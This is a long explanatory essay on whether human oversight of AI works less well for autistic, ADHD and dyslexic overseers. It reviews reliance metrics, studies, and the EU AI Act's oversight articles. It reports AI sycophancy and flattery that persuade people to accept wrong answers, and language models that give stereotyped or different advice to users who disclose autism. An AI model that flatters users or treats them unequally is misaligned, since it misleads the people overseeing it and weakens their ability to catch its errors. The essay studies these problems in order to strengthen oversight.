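# Whether human oversight of AI assumes a neurotypical overseer

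## What an overseer of AI has to do, and what "neurotypical" means

A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and rates it 70 on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). An AI system's rating of 83 then appears beside hers, and she can keep her rating or change it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists rate 24 lesions each in this way, and arranged for the AI to be wrong about five of them. The participants knew that the system was right about 80% of the time, but not which of its answers were wrong.

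The dermatologist is carrying out human oversight of AI, which means that a person monitors what a system does and can correct, reject or stop it. Some overseers are professionals with an assigned duty, which the law requires for certain high-risk systems. Others are ordinary people deciding whether to believe a chatbot. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, notes that the European Union's AI Act puts no such duty on private users, but much of the mental work is the same, and the word "overseer" can reasonably cover both.

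This arrangement may not work equally well for every kind of mind. Küper and colleagues asked their participants about age, gender, experience and several personality traits, but not whether they were autistic or had ADHD or dyslexia. Few studies of oversight ask this. If people in these groups notice different things, tire at different points or defer to a machine more or less readily than others, a design that works on average may still fail some of them.

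### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it. She needs causal power, a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button would not give her. She needs self-control, which means she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the job determines how much is enough.

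The conditions draw on different mental abilities. Epistemic access depends partly on what the system's designers choose to display and partly on the overseer's own thinking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide that thinking into detecting a relevant cue and interpreting it. Detecting a cue requires selective attention and, when the output is text, fluent reading. To interpret the cue, the overseer has to hold the output in working memory, compare it with what she knows and judge how serious the mismatch is. Gaube and colleagues add that prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of an error affect this judgement.

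Causal power depends mostly on the machine, but Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can remove it. If the option to override lasts only a fraction of a second, a person who cannot respond in time has no causal power, so processing speed matters too. Self-control requires sustained attention and the ability to resist clicking "accept" out of habit. Fitting intentions depend on motivation and a willingness to disagree. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let an error stand because she doubts she could justify the override.

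Sterz and colleagues' account of self-control contains an assumption about the overseer. They imagine someone watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that "a normal person cannot help but let their mind wander", and conclude that this kind of oversight would fail. Gaube and colleagues likewise observe that people in general are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. The vehicle example uses an unspecified normal person as the standard. Yet if one person's attention lapses after ten minutes and another's after an hour, the same control room can satisfy the condition for the second person and not for the first. The example overlooks this difference, although the definition allows for it by concerning a particular person in a particular job.

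### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is a belief or feeling that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser but reject one recommendation.

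People's trust in an AI is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, which explains about 18% of the variation. The link was weaker among the dermatologists, whose trust scores explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on the AI because it had social advantages over asking a human expert, even though they doubted its competence, citing its hallucinations and shallow reasoning.

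Some everyday users say they trust AI less when the stakes are higher. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter and 70 to 80% when it would. This describes the respondent's attitude but does not show whether they caught any errors. A survey finding that autistic people trust AI more or less than others do would have the same limitation.

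What oversight needs is calibrated reliance: following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting right output. The obvious way to measure these is to count how often people accept good advice and refuse bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that such a count cannot separate a person whom the AI persuaded from one who would have given the same answer alone. They therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. This gives two measures:

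- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect overseer would score 1 on each. One can change without the other. When Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI's classification raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70%.

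Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used this pair of measures. They concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, so even the better measures have mostly been used on people with no professional stake in the task.

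The dermatologists switched to the right answer on 139 of the 1,384 occasions (10%) when they started out wrong and the AI was right. They kept the right answer on 487 of the 569 occasions (86%) when they started out right and the AI was wrong. This second figure, relative self-reliance, measures resistance to being misled, but not how many errors get past the overseer, because it leaves out cases where the overseer and the AI are both wrong at first. The AI gave wrong advice 1,115 times in all, and on nearly half of those occasions the dermatologist's first answer was also wrong. (Küper and colleagues scored any slider position between 41 and 60 as wrong, so some of these first answers were closer to "undecided".) Across all 1,115 occasions, the final answer was right only 44% of the time.

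### Two overseers compared

Accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, overruling the AI always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Right AI answers overruled | 4 | 20 |
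| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong AI answers caught | 5 | 15 |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 81 | 75 |

A is more accurate, by 81 to 75, but catches only a quarter of the AI's errors, while B catches three-quarters. B also rejects 20 good answers. Accepting everything, as if there were no overseer, would score 80, which is five points better than B and one point worse than A.

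Signal detection theory, a set of tools from the study of perception, separates two things that the accuracy score runs together: how well someone can tell wrong answers from right ones, and how much evidence they want before they object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI work. Let H be the share of errors the person corrects and F the share of correct statements the person wrongly changes. Sensitivity is then

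d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. For A, H is 5/20 and F is 4/80, which gives a d′ of about 0.97. For B, H is 15/20 and F is 20/80, and d′ is about 1.35. So B, the less accurate overseer, is the better judge of which answers are wrong.

B loses on accuracy because B objects too readily for a system that is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the same effect, finding that generally leaning towards acceptance raises the joint score when the AI is more accurate than the person. If there are four right answers for every wrong one and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal overseer objects only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. B objects when the evidence is even slightly more likely to come from a wrong answer. If B adopted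 the stricter threshold with the same ability to detect errors, the standard model predicts about 84 correct answers, more than A could reach with any threshold.

Whether A or B should get the job depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A makes 15 misses and 4 needless corrections, while B makes 5 misses and 20 needless corrections, so their mistakes do equal harm overall if a miss is 1.6 times as harmful as a needless correction. B is the better overseer if the ratio is higher than that. It may be far higher in cancer screening and is probably lower in sorting routine email.

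Accuracy alone also cannot explain a difference between groups. Suppose an experiment found that participants with ADHD gave less accurate final answers than others when an AI advised them. They might be worse at spotting its errors. Or, like B, they might spot more errors but object too often, in which case feedback about how often the AI is right could help more than training in error detection. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal scores can also hide different thresholds and therefore different kinds of error. The table above cannot be used to calculate the two measures of Schemmer and colleagues, because it does not record what A and B would have answered unaided.

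### Neurodivergence, diagnoses and trait scores

A neurodivergent person has a mind that works differently from the statistical norm, and everyone else is neurotypical. The word "neurodivergent" came out of advocacy, not medicine, and there is no test for who counts as neurodivergent, but autism, ADHD and dyslexia are the usual examples. Clinicians diagnose autism from difficulties in social communication and interaction together with restricted and repetitive behaviours. ADHD involves lasting inattention, hyperactivity-impulsivity, or both, and dyslexia is a difficulty in reading and spelling words accurately and fluently.

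A diagnosis is a clinician's yes-or-no judgement, usually based on an interview, observation and the person's history. A trait score is a number from a questionnaire that anyone can fill in. The Autism-Spectrum Quotient, for instance, has 50 items on matters such as social skills, imagination and attention to detail, and gives a total from 0 to 50. *Obsessional thinking and autistic traits* puts the threshold for a high probability of meeting the criteria for autism at 26, but many people score high without being autistic. Some people identify as autistic without a diagnosis, and studies differ on whether to count them.

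The categories overlap. Many autistic people also meet the criteria for ADHD, although until 2013 the standard American diagnostic manual did not allow clinicians to diagnose both in the same person. A high score on an autism trait questionnaire may also reflect something other than autism. In one study pooled in *The association between autism and psychosis*, 36 people with schizophrenic psychosis scored almost one and a half standard deviations higher on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient than 49 people from the general population.

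People who share a diagnosis also differ from one another. *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism* (Banker, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 50% and 85% of autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. The relation between self-reports and clinicians' ratings varies too. In *Sex differences in autism spectrum disorder*, autistic women rated their own traits higher than autistic men did, while clinicians rated the women's traits lower than the men's. An average for "autistic overseers" would combine people whose difficulties and strengths in checking an AI's work have little in common.

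Researchers often study autistic traits in students or online volunteers, who are easier to recruit than diagnosed adults. These samples may include very few autistic people. In *Theta-gamma phase amplitude coupling serves as a marker of social cognition*, the "high autistic traits" group had 49 members, of whom 20 scored above 26 and three reported a diagnosis. A trend across the ordinary range of scores may not continue into the range where most autistic people score. The scores themselves may also not be comparable. *Comparing autism traits*, published in The Transmitter, reports that one popular questionnaire measures the same traits in autistic and non-autistic people, but that identical scores can reflect different degrees of a trait.

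Banker and colleagues tested whether online volunteers with high autism-trait scores can stand in for people with a diagnosis. They compared 56 adults with clinician-confirmed autism, 56 high-trait volunteers whose questionnaire scores were similar, and 56 low-trait volunteers. In one task, participants accepted or refused offers from two teams to split $20, and refusing one team's offers led to better offers later. The diagnosed participants felt less control over the offers than the volunteers did, and refused fewer of the high offers. The high-trait and low-trait volunteers did not differ in how much control they felt, so a researcher who tested only them would have concluded that autism makes no difference to it.

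The study has weaknesses. The diagnosed group took part in person and the volunteers online, so the setting may account for some of the gap. The high-trait volunteers were also the more socially anxious group. The Transmitter's *Researchers dispute value of self-reports for autism traits* reports that the questionnaire's developers did not design it for autistic people. Other questionnaires may suit them better. English, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation of the Comprehensive Autistic Trait Inventory*, tested a newer 42-item questionnaire on 1,322 autistic and 1,279 non-autistic adults and found it reliable and accurate. A sound questionnaire would remove one objection to trait studies, but a trait study of students would still not be a study of autistic people.

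Findings about autistic traits are still some evidence about autistic people, because autism and autistic traits appear to be related. *The Comprehensive Autistic Trait Inventory (CATI)* cites twin studies that put the heritability of autism at 70 to 81% and that of autistic traits in the general population at 62 to 76%, along with evidence that some of the same genetic variants contribute to both. A pattern among students who score high on autistic traits is therefore a reason to look for the same pattern in autistic people. *Less Illusion of a Just World in People with Formally Diagnosed Autism* recommends studying both groups for this reason, but warns against treating them as equivalent. Until someone has studied both groups on a given task, a correlation among undergraduates is weak evidence of how an autistic radiologist would check an AI's report.

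## Four answers to the question

There are at least four possible answers to whether human oversight of AI works less well for some kinds of mind. The first is that designers build for a typical mind and leave other people with misplaced trust. The second is that nearly everyone oversees AI badly, so neurotype makes little difference. The third is that some neurodivergent people would oversee AI better than most people. The fourth is that the problem is AI systems that are hard to check or that treat people differently. The people who defend these answers, or whose findings support them, rarely address one another, and they disagree less often than it first appears.

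### Designers build for a typical mind

An AI's designers decide how it words its answers, when it warns of uncertainty and how it explains itself. If they picture a neurotypical user, people whose attention, reading or social cognition works differently may interpret the same output in another way. The design could then lead most people to trust the AI about the right amount but others to trust it too much or too little, and a test that reported only the average would not show this.

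There is some evidence about which users designers have in mind. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who build chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. Twelve had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users. One had added a screen reader for blind users and another had catered for colour-blind users, but neither knew what a neurodivergent user might need. A third suggested "some extra persuasive intervention tools" for neurodivergent people, assuming they lack motivation. Persuasive tools are close to the opposite of what an overseer needs. Rizvi and colleagues use the term neuronormativity for the underlying habit of treating neurotypical social behaviour as the norm for everyone. However, they studied how human-like AI communicates, not tools for overseeing it.

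Some users and advocates have reached a similar conclusion. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Reddit user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical". Olusunle's World Economic Forum article, *How neurodivergent minds could humanize AI governance*, argues that most AI frameworks reflect neurotypical assumptions and calls for teams led by neurodivergent people to audit AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Neurodiversity, and Trust*, Horvat and Horvat (2025) worry that an AI which helps someone with social cues and schoolwork may also begin to shape that person's identity. They also assert, without citing evidence, that the boundary between the real and the artificial is "exceptionally thin" in autism. None of these sources measured whether neurodivergent people follow AI advice more than they should.

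The claim that averages hide differences between users has better support. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 16 experiments in which 1,016 people read descriptions of office software with AI features. In each experiment, one version of the product followed a published design guideline and the other broke it. Participants rated, among other things, how much they would trust each version, feel in control of it and find it useful. The researchers then split the participants by five cognitive styles, such as how averse they were to risk when using technology and whether they gathered information thoroughly or selectively, and counted 112 patterns that the averages had concealed.

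In one of these experiments, the better version had a button that explained why the system had acted as it did. People felt more in control with the button on average, but the ratings of both versions clustered into a low group and a high group. Attitude to risk helped explain this split. Without the button, 61% of the people who did not feel in control were risk-averse, while 67% of those who did were risk-tolerant. By contrast, when a product lacked a visible button for turning on an AI feature, the risk-tolerant participants felt less in control than the risk-averse ones.

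These ratings measure how people felt about imaginary products, not whether they accepted wrong answers, and risk aversion is not a diagnosis. Anderson and colleagues also chose which gaps to test after plotting the data, so chance may account for some of the 112. Industry teams have still been able to use their method. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) describes three AI product teams that used the same five styles to find and fix "inclusivity bugs", places where a product fails people at one end of a style. Experiments on reliance could likewise break their results down by diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which tested ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, already broke its results down by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

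### Nearly everyone shares the weaknesses

A sceptic could accept that averages hide differences between people and still doubt that neurotype matters much. Nobody seems to have argued this in reply to the complaint that oversight assumes a typical mind, so the argument below is reconstructed from studies of people in general.

People in some of those studies performed very poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Some participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. They came to follow a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded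 people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. The questions were deliberately hard (students in a preliminary test got 47% right, with two options to choose from), so an expert working in her own field might do better.

Other studies of general samples found related weaknesses. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. After accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, Cheng, Lee and colleagues concluded in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that "almost anyone can be susceptible" to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much.

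If ordinary overseers fail this often, the most urgent remedies are probably ones that everyone needs, such as prompt feedback about which answers were right. People with the same diagnosis also differ so much that a diagnosis may predict little about how someone would oversee an AI. If autistic people were on average 0.3 standard deviations worse than others at detecting an AI's errors, and both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the two distributions would overlap by 88%. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, whether someone was autistic would explain only about 2% of the variation in scores.

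The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion, because a small difference in averages has a larger effect at the extremes. The difference here explains 2% of the variation, but if an employer set a minimum standard that 5% of non-autistic overseers failed, about 9% of autistic overseers would fail it.

More basically, a study that does not record neurotype cannot show that everyone shares a weakness equally. Carik and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 20% of people are neurodivergent. If 15% of the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were neurodivergent, the always-wrong chatbot's 48% success rate could mean that it persuaded everyone about equally often, or that it persuaded neurodivergent participants 70% of the time and the others 44% of the time. The average would be the same in both cases. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that "almost anyone can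 be susceptible" does not mean that everyone is equally susceptible.

### Himmelreich's argument against human oversight

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has drawn the most radical conclusion from people's general weaknesses. In a February 2026 talk, Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argued against the near-universal advice to keep a human overseer in charge of AI. With its unstated step added, the argument runs as follows:

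1. Human oversight of AI requires people who are good at it.
2. When an AI advises them, people mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
3. People follow advice less when they think a case is easy.
4. So they reject the AI's advice at the moments when it would help them most.
5. People who know this about themselves should therefore commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. If they do not, third parties may make the commitment for them.

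An invented example shows how the argument can succeed. A doctor and an AI each judge 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. The doctor gets 48 of the easy cases and 28 of the hard ones right, and the AI gets 45 and 40. If she could tell which cases were hard, she would do best to defer on those and decide the rest herself, for a score of 88. But suppose she mistakes half of the hard cases for easy ones. She then defers on only 25 hard cases, of which the AI gets 20 right, and she gets 14 of the other 25 right herself. Her total is 82, less than the 85 she would have scored by deferring on every case.

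Some independent evidence supports Himmelreich's premise about misjudgement. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which people checked facts with an AI's help. The team compared participants with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. Participants fell short mostly because they overrated their own information, rather than because they underrated the AI's. Overconfidence in one's own information is close to misjudging difficulty, but not the same.

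Committing in advance to defer to the AI helps only if the AI is better than the person at the hard cases and its ordinary mistakes are the main danger. If the overseer's job is to stop a system that has malfunctioned or been tampered with, a promise to defer prevents them from doing it. Himmelreich limits the conclusion to "some situations", which may be enough to answer this objection. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, starts from similar doubts about human judgement but treats oversight as a necessary safeguard that needs a different design.

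The strength of Himmelreich's argument could also depend on the overseer's neurotype. In the example, the doctor should defer on everything only if she mistakes more than a quarter of the hard cases for easy ones, so someone who mistakes a tenth of them should keep deciding. If autistic people or people with ADHD judge difficulty more or less accurately than others, the case for deferring is weaker or stronger for them, and a rule based on the average person would remove some good overseers.

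### Some neurodivergent people may oversee better

An overseer who defers to confident-sounding AI output, or to colleagues who have already accepted it, protects nobody. Hartman and Hartman (2024), in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace*, argue that autistic people are less swayed by others' opinions and actions, which makes autistic employees more likely to speak up when something is wrong. They also cite research that found autistic people less prone to several common biases, such as letting the wording of a choice affect the decision. Olusunle claims more broadly that neurodivergent thinkers often spot "cracks in the system" before anyone else, but offers no evidence. If either claim also holds for overseeing AI, an organisation that treats the neurotypical overseer as its standard may be overlooking some of its best candidates.

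Hartman and Hartman wrote about colleagues, so extending their argument to AI means assuming that someone who resists social pressure from people will also resist a machine. This assumption is plausible for chatbots, whose influence may be partly social. Jones and colleagues found that conversation with a chatbot persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The assumption is less plausible for a number, like the malignancy rating that the dermatologists saw, because it exerts little social pressure.

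People can also resist AI advice without judging it well. Someone who ignored all advice would score a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance but 0 on relative AI reliance. An experiment would show that autistic people oversee AI better only if they rejected more of its wrong advice without rejecting correspondingly more of its right advice.

An average advantage can also become a flattering stereotype. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, point out that positive stereotypes, such as the idea that autistic people are especially honest or intelligent, also do harm by oversimplifying autistic people's lives. An employer who hired autistic people on the assumption that they are naturally good at catching errors would be relying on such a stereotype. Hartman and Hartman's argument concerns only autism, so it gives no reason to expect the same advantage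 in people with ADHD or dyslexia.

### The fault lies in the system

British activists developed the social model of disability in the 1970s, and the sociologist Mike Oliver named it in the early 1980s. The model distinguishes impairment from disability. An impairment is a feature of a person, such as being unable to walk. A disability is the exclusion that results when other people build the world without that person in mind, for example by putting steps at a courthouse entrance. In the rival medical model, the problem lies in the person's body or mind and the remedy is treatment. Carik and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which autistic people saw autism as a natural form of human diversity, while researchers often adopted the medical model.

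A supporter of the social model would look first at what the overseer has to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The details a reviewer needs are dense and lengthy, appear rapidly, and are scattered across components that can change or disappear, and the review tools are poorly designed. Most people would miss errors in such material. A dyslexic engineer might miss more than her colleagues, but on the social model that would be a reason to change the material, perhaps by adding a short summary or a diagram, before drawing conclusions about her.

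Rizvi and colleagues draw on a related idea, the double empathy problem, which holds that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people run in both directions rather than coming from a deficit in the autistic person. They cite evidence that autistic people have high rapport with one another. If a chatbot imitates neurotypical ways of writing, an autistic user who misreads how certain it sounds may be experiencing the same kind of mismatch.

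A system can also give different people different output to check. Wohn and colleagues found that language models changed their advice when a user disclosed autism. Two users equally good at spotting errors could therefore end up with different amounts of misplaced trust because one received worse advice. An experiment that gave everyone identical output could not detect this.

The social model has critics, some of them disabled. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare has argued that impairments impose real limits in any surroundings, and Horvat and Horvat note that some people with an autism diagnosis consider it a disorder and hope for a cure. Some oversight jobs also have demands that redesign can reduce but not remove. Someone supervising a self-driving vehicle has to notice a problem in time to stop it, however clear the display is.

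### Where the answers conflict

The modest claim that most people oversee AI badly is compatible with all the other answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes this claim and also criticizes the systems, listing people's cognitive biases alongside poor tools. Only the stronger claim, that neurotype makes no practical difference, conflicts with the views that designs made for typical minds fail some people and that some neurodivergent people have an advantage.

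Those last two ideas can both be true, even of the same person. An autistic overseer might resist a sycophantic chatbot's flattery yet misread the phrases it uses to signal doubt. Their overall performance would then depend on the task. People with different diagnoses might also differ from the neurotypical average in opposite directions, so an experiment that combined them into a single "neurodivergent" group could show no difference.

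People who blame typical-mind design and people who blame the system agree that designers should change something, but may disagree about what. If the design fits some users poorly, one remedy is to let the system adapt to each user's diagnosis. This needs care, because the models that Wohn and colleagues studied became more stereotyped when they were told that a user was autistic. Making the output easier for everyone to check avoids that risk, but may not be enough for people whose needs are unusual.

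### The facts that would decide between them

The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments could answer.

1. Does reliance differ between diagnosed groups and others? If large groups doing the same task had almost the same relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, neurotype would matter little, at least for that task. If a neurodivergent group accepted more wrong advice than others, that would support the complaint about typical-mind design. A finding that it accepted less, while still accepting good advice, would support the claim of an advantage.

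2. Do safeguards carry over from one group to another? A delay before the AI's answer appears might give most people time to think but cause someone with ADHD to lose the thread. A safeguard can raise the average while making some people worse off, so experimenters need to measure its effect in each group separately.

3. Does the ability to detect errors differ? The measure to compare here is sensitivity, d′. The answer may vary with the kind of error. Someone who notices a wrong digit in a table may not notice a missing argument in an essay.

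4. Do sycophancy and persuasion affect some people more than others? An experimenter would have to compare how far an agreeable or persuasive AI moves each group with how far a neutral one does. A group that began with more trust in AI would otherwise look more susceptible even if flattery had no extra effect on it.

5. Is the cause the person or the system? One test is to keep the people the same and change the system, for instance by reading the output aloud to dyslexic overseers. If their disadvantage disappeared, a change of format would be enough to fix it, although their reading difficulty would still be part of the explanation. If it remained after several redesigns, the case for a difference in the overseers themselves would be stronger. A separate test is to send the same questions to an AI with and without a disclosed diagnosis, which reveals unequal treatment before any overseer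 is involved.

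## What laws and validation studies assume about the overseer

We can test part of the complaint about typical-mind design by reading the rules on human oversight and the studies of reliance, without running an experiment. If they assume a neurotypical overseer, that should show in the wording of the rules and in how the studies choose and describe their participants.

Lawmakers can write an assumption about the overseer into a rule, for example by requiring every overseer to check a page of text within a minute. They can also leave a gap, which whoever applies the rule may fill with a typical person in mind. Changing a written assumption requires an amendment, but guidance or a technical standard may be enough to fill a gap.

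### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys an AI tool for judging skin lesions, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the dermatologist is the overseer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the main rule on oversight, requires providers to supply the system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled" to do five things:

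- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Together these abilities give the overseer what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Knowing about automation bias may help an overseer with self-control, but they can still give in to it.

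Article 14 describes the overseer only as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. It does not mention disability, attention or reading. The word "enabled" could mean that the system must suit each person who gets the job. Then an interface that a dyslexic overseer cannot interpret breaks the rule when she is on duty. It could also mean that the system must suit a competent person in general, in which case a provider might comply by testing it on average users. The article adds "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for both interpretations.

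Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although law enforcement and border control can be exempt. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 4% of false matches, but if they always make the same mistakes, both confirm 20%. This is a reason to choose two people who notice different things, but Article 14 requires only that both have the necessary competence, training and authority.

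*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is wrong about skills, which "competence" covers, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions attention or motivation.

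Article 26 does not define "competence" or "support", and how a deployer interprets them could determine who gets the job. A hospital might conclude that a radiologist with ADHD is not competent to monitor an AI for four hours at a stretch, and replace her. Or it might treat shorter sessions as the support she needs. Article 26 lets deployers organise oversight as they like, but it preserves their duties under other laws, including the duty in EU employment law to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. A hospital that replaced her without considering shorter sessions might be breaking that law.

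*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The division of responsibility between providers and deployers creates a similar problem for neurodivergent overseers. The provider usually designs the interface without knowing who will use it, and the deployer, who knows the overseer, may be unable to change it.

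### Which differences between people the Act mentions

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which also set new dates. The table below draws on that regulation and on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Provision | Whose characteristics it mentions | Characteristics mentioned | Applies from |
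|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Staff who operate AI | Technical knowledge, experience, education, training | February 2025 (amended July 2026) |
| Article 5(1)(b), exploiting vulnerabilities | People whom the AI harms or manipulates | Age, disability, social or economic situation | February 2025 |
| Article 9(5), reducing risks | Deployers | Technical knowledge, experience, education, training | December 2027 or August 2028 |
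| Article 13(3)(b), instructions for use | People on whom the AI is used | Membership of "specific" groups | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14(4), oversight | Overseers | None | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 16(l), accessibility | Users, through other EU laws | Disability | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(2), assigning oversight | Overseers | Competence, training, authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |

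The December 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed these duties partly because the technical standards were late, so Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. Even after these dates, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

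Articles 4 and 9(5) come closest to assuming a typical mind. Both list ways in which the people using an AI may differ, but the lists cover only what a person has learned or experienced, not how they pay attention, remember or read. However, both articles also mention the context of use, and neither prevents a company from considering cognitive differences, so they leave these differences out without explicitly assuming a typical mind.

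The 2026 amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Companies now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One reason lawmakers gave was the burden on smaller companies. An employer who gives everyone the same written course may now find it easier to comply, even if a dyslexic employee learns little from it.

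The Act addresses differences among the people on whom an AI is used more closely than differences among the people who oversee it. Under Article 13, the instructions must report, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of the people it is used on. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the system to be sufficiently representative of them. The company selling the skin-lesion tool might therefore have to report the tool's accuracy on darker skin, but neither article requires the company to report whether dermatologists with ADHD catch fewer of the tool's errors.

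### Disability as a feature of the user

The Act also takes account of disabled people who use AI, not only those affected by it. Article 16(l) requires providers to make high-risk systems comply with two EU accessibility laws. According to recital 80, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim is full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", including people with disabilities. Overseers use AI, so that aim covers disabled overseers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, companies preparing for the Act have paid this requirement far less attention than others, such as risk classification and oversight.

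According to the European Union's *Accessibility requirements for services and products*, products and services should, for instance, offer different ways to enter and receive information, have a consistent layout and give people enough time to complete tasks. With these features, a dyslexic overseer could listen to a report instead of reading it, and someone who needs longer to respond would still have time to override the system.

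However, these requirements cover whether people can use a system, not whether they trust it the right amount. An interface could meet all of them while its users accepted most of the AI's errors.

The scope of Article 16(l) is also unclear. It could apply the two accessibility laws' requirements to every high-risk system, or only to systems those laws already cover. One law applies to public bodies' websites and apps, and the other to certain products and services, so on the narrower reading a tool that only a hospital's own doctors use might be exempt. Businesses can also argue that compliance would be a disproportionate burden.

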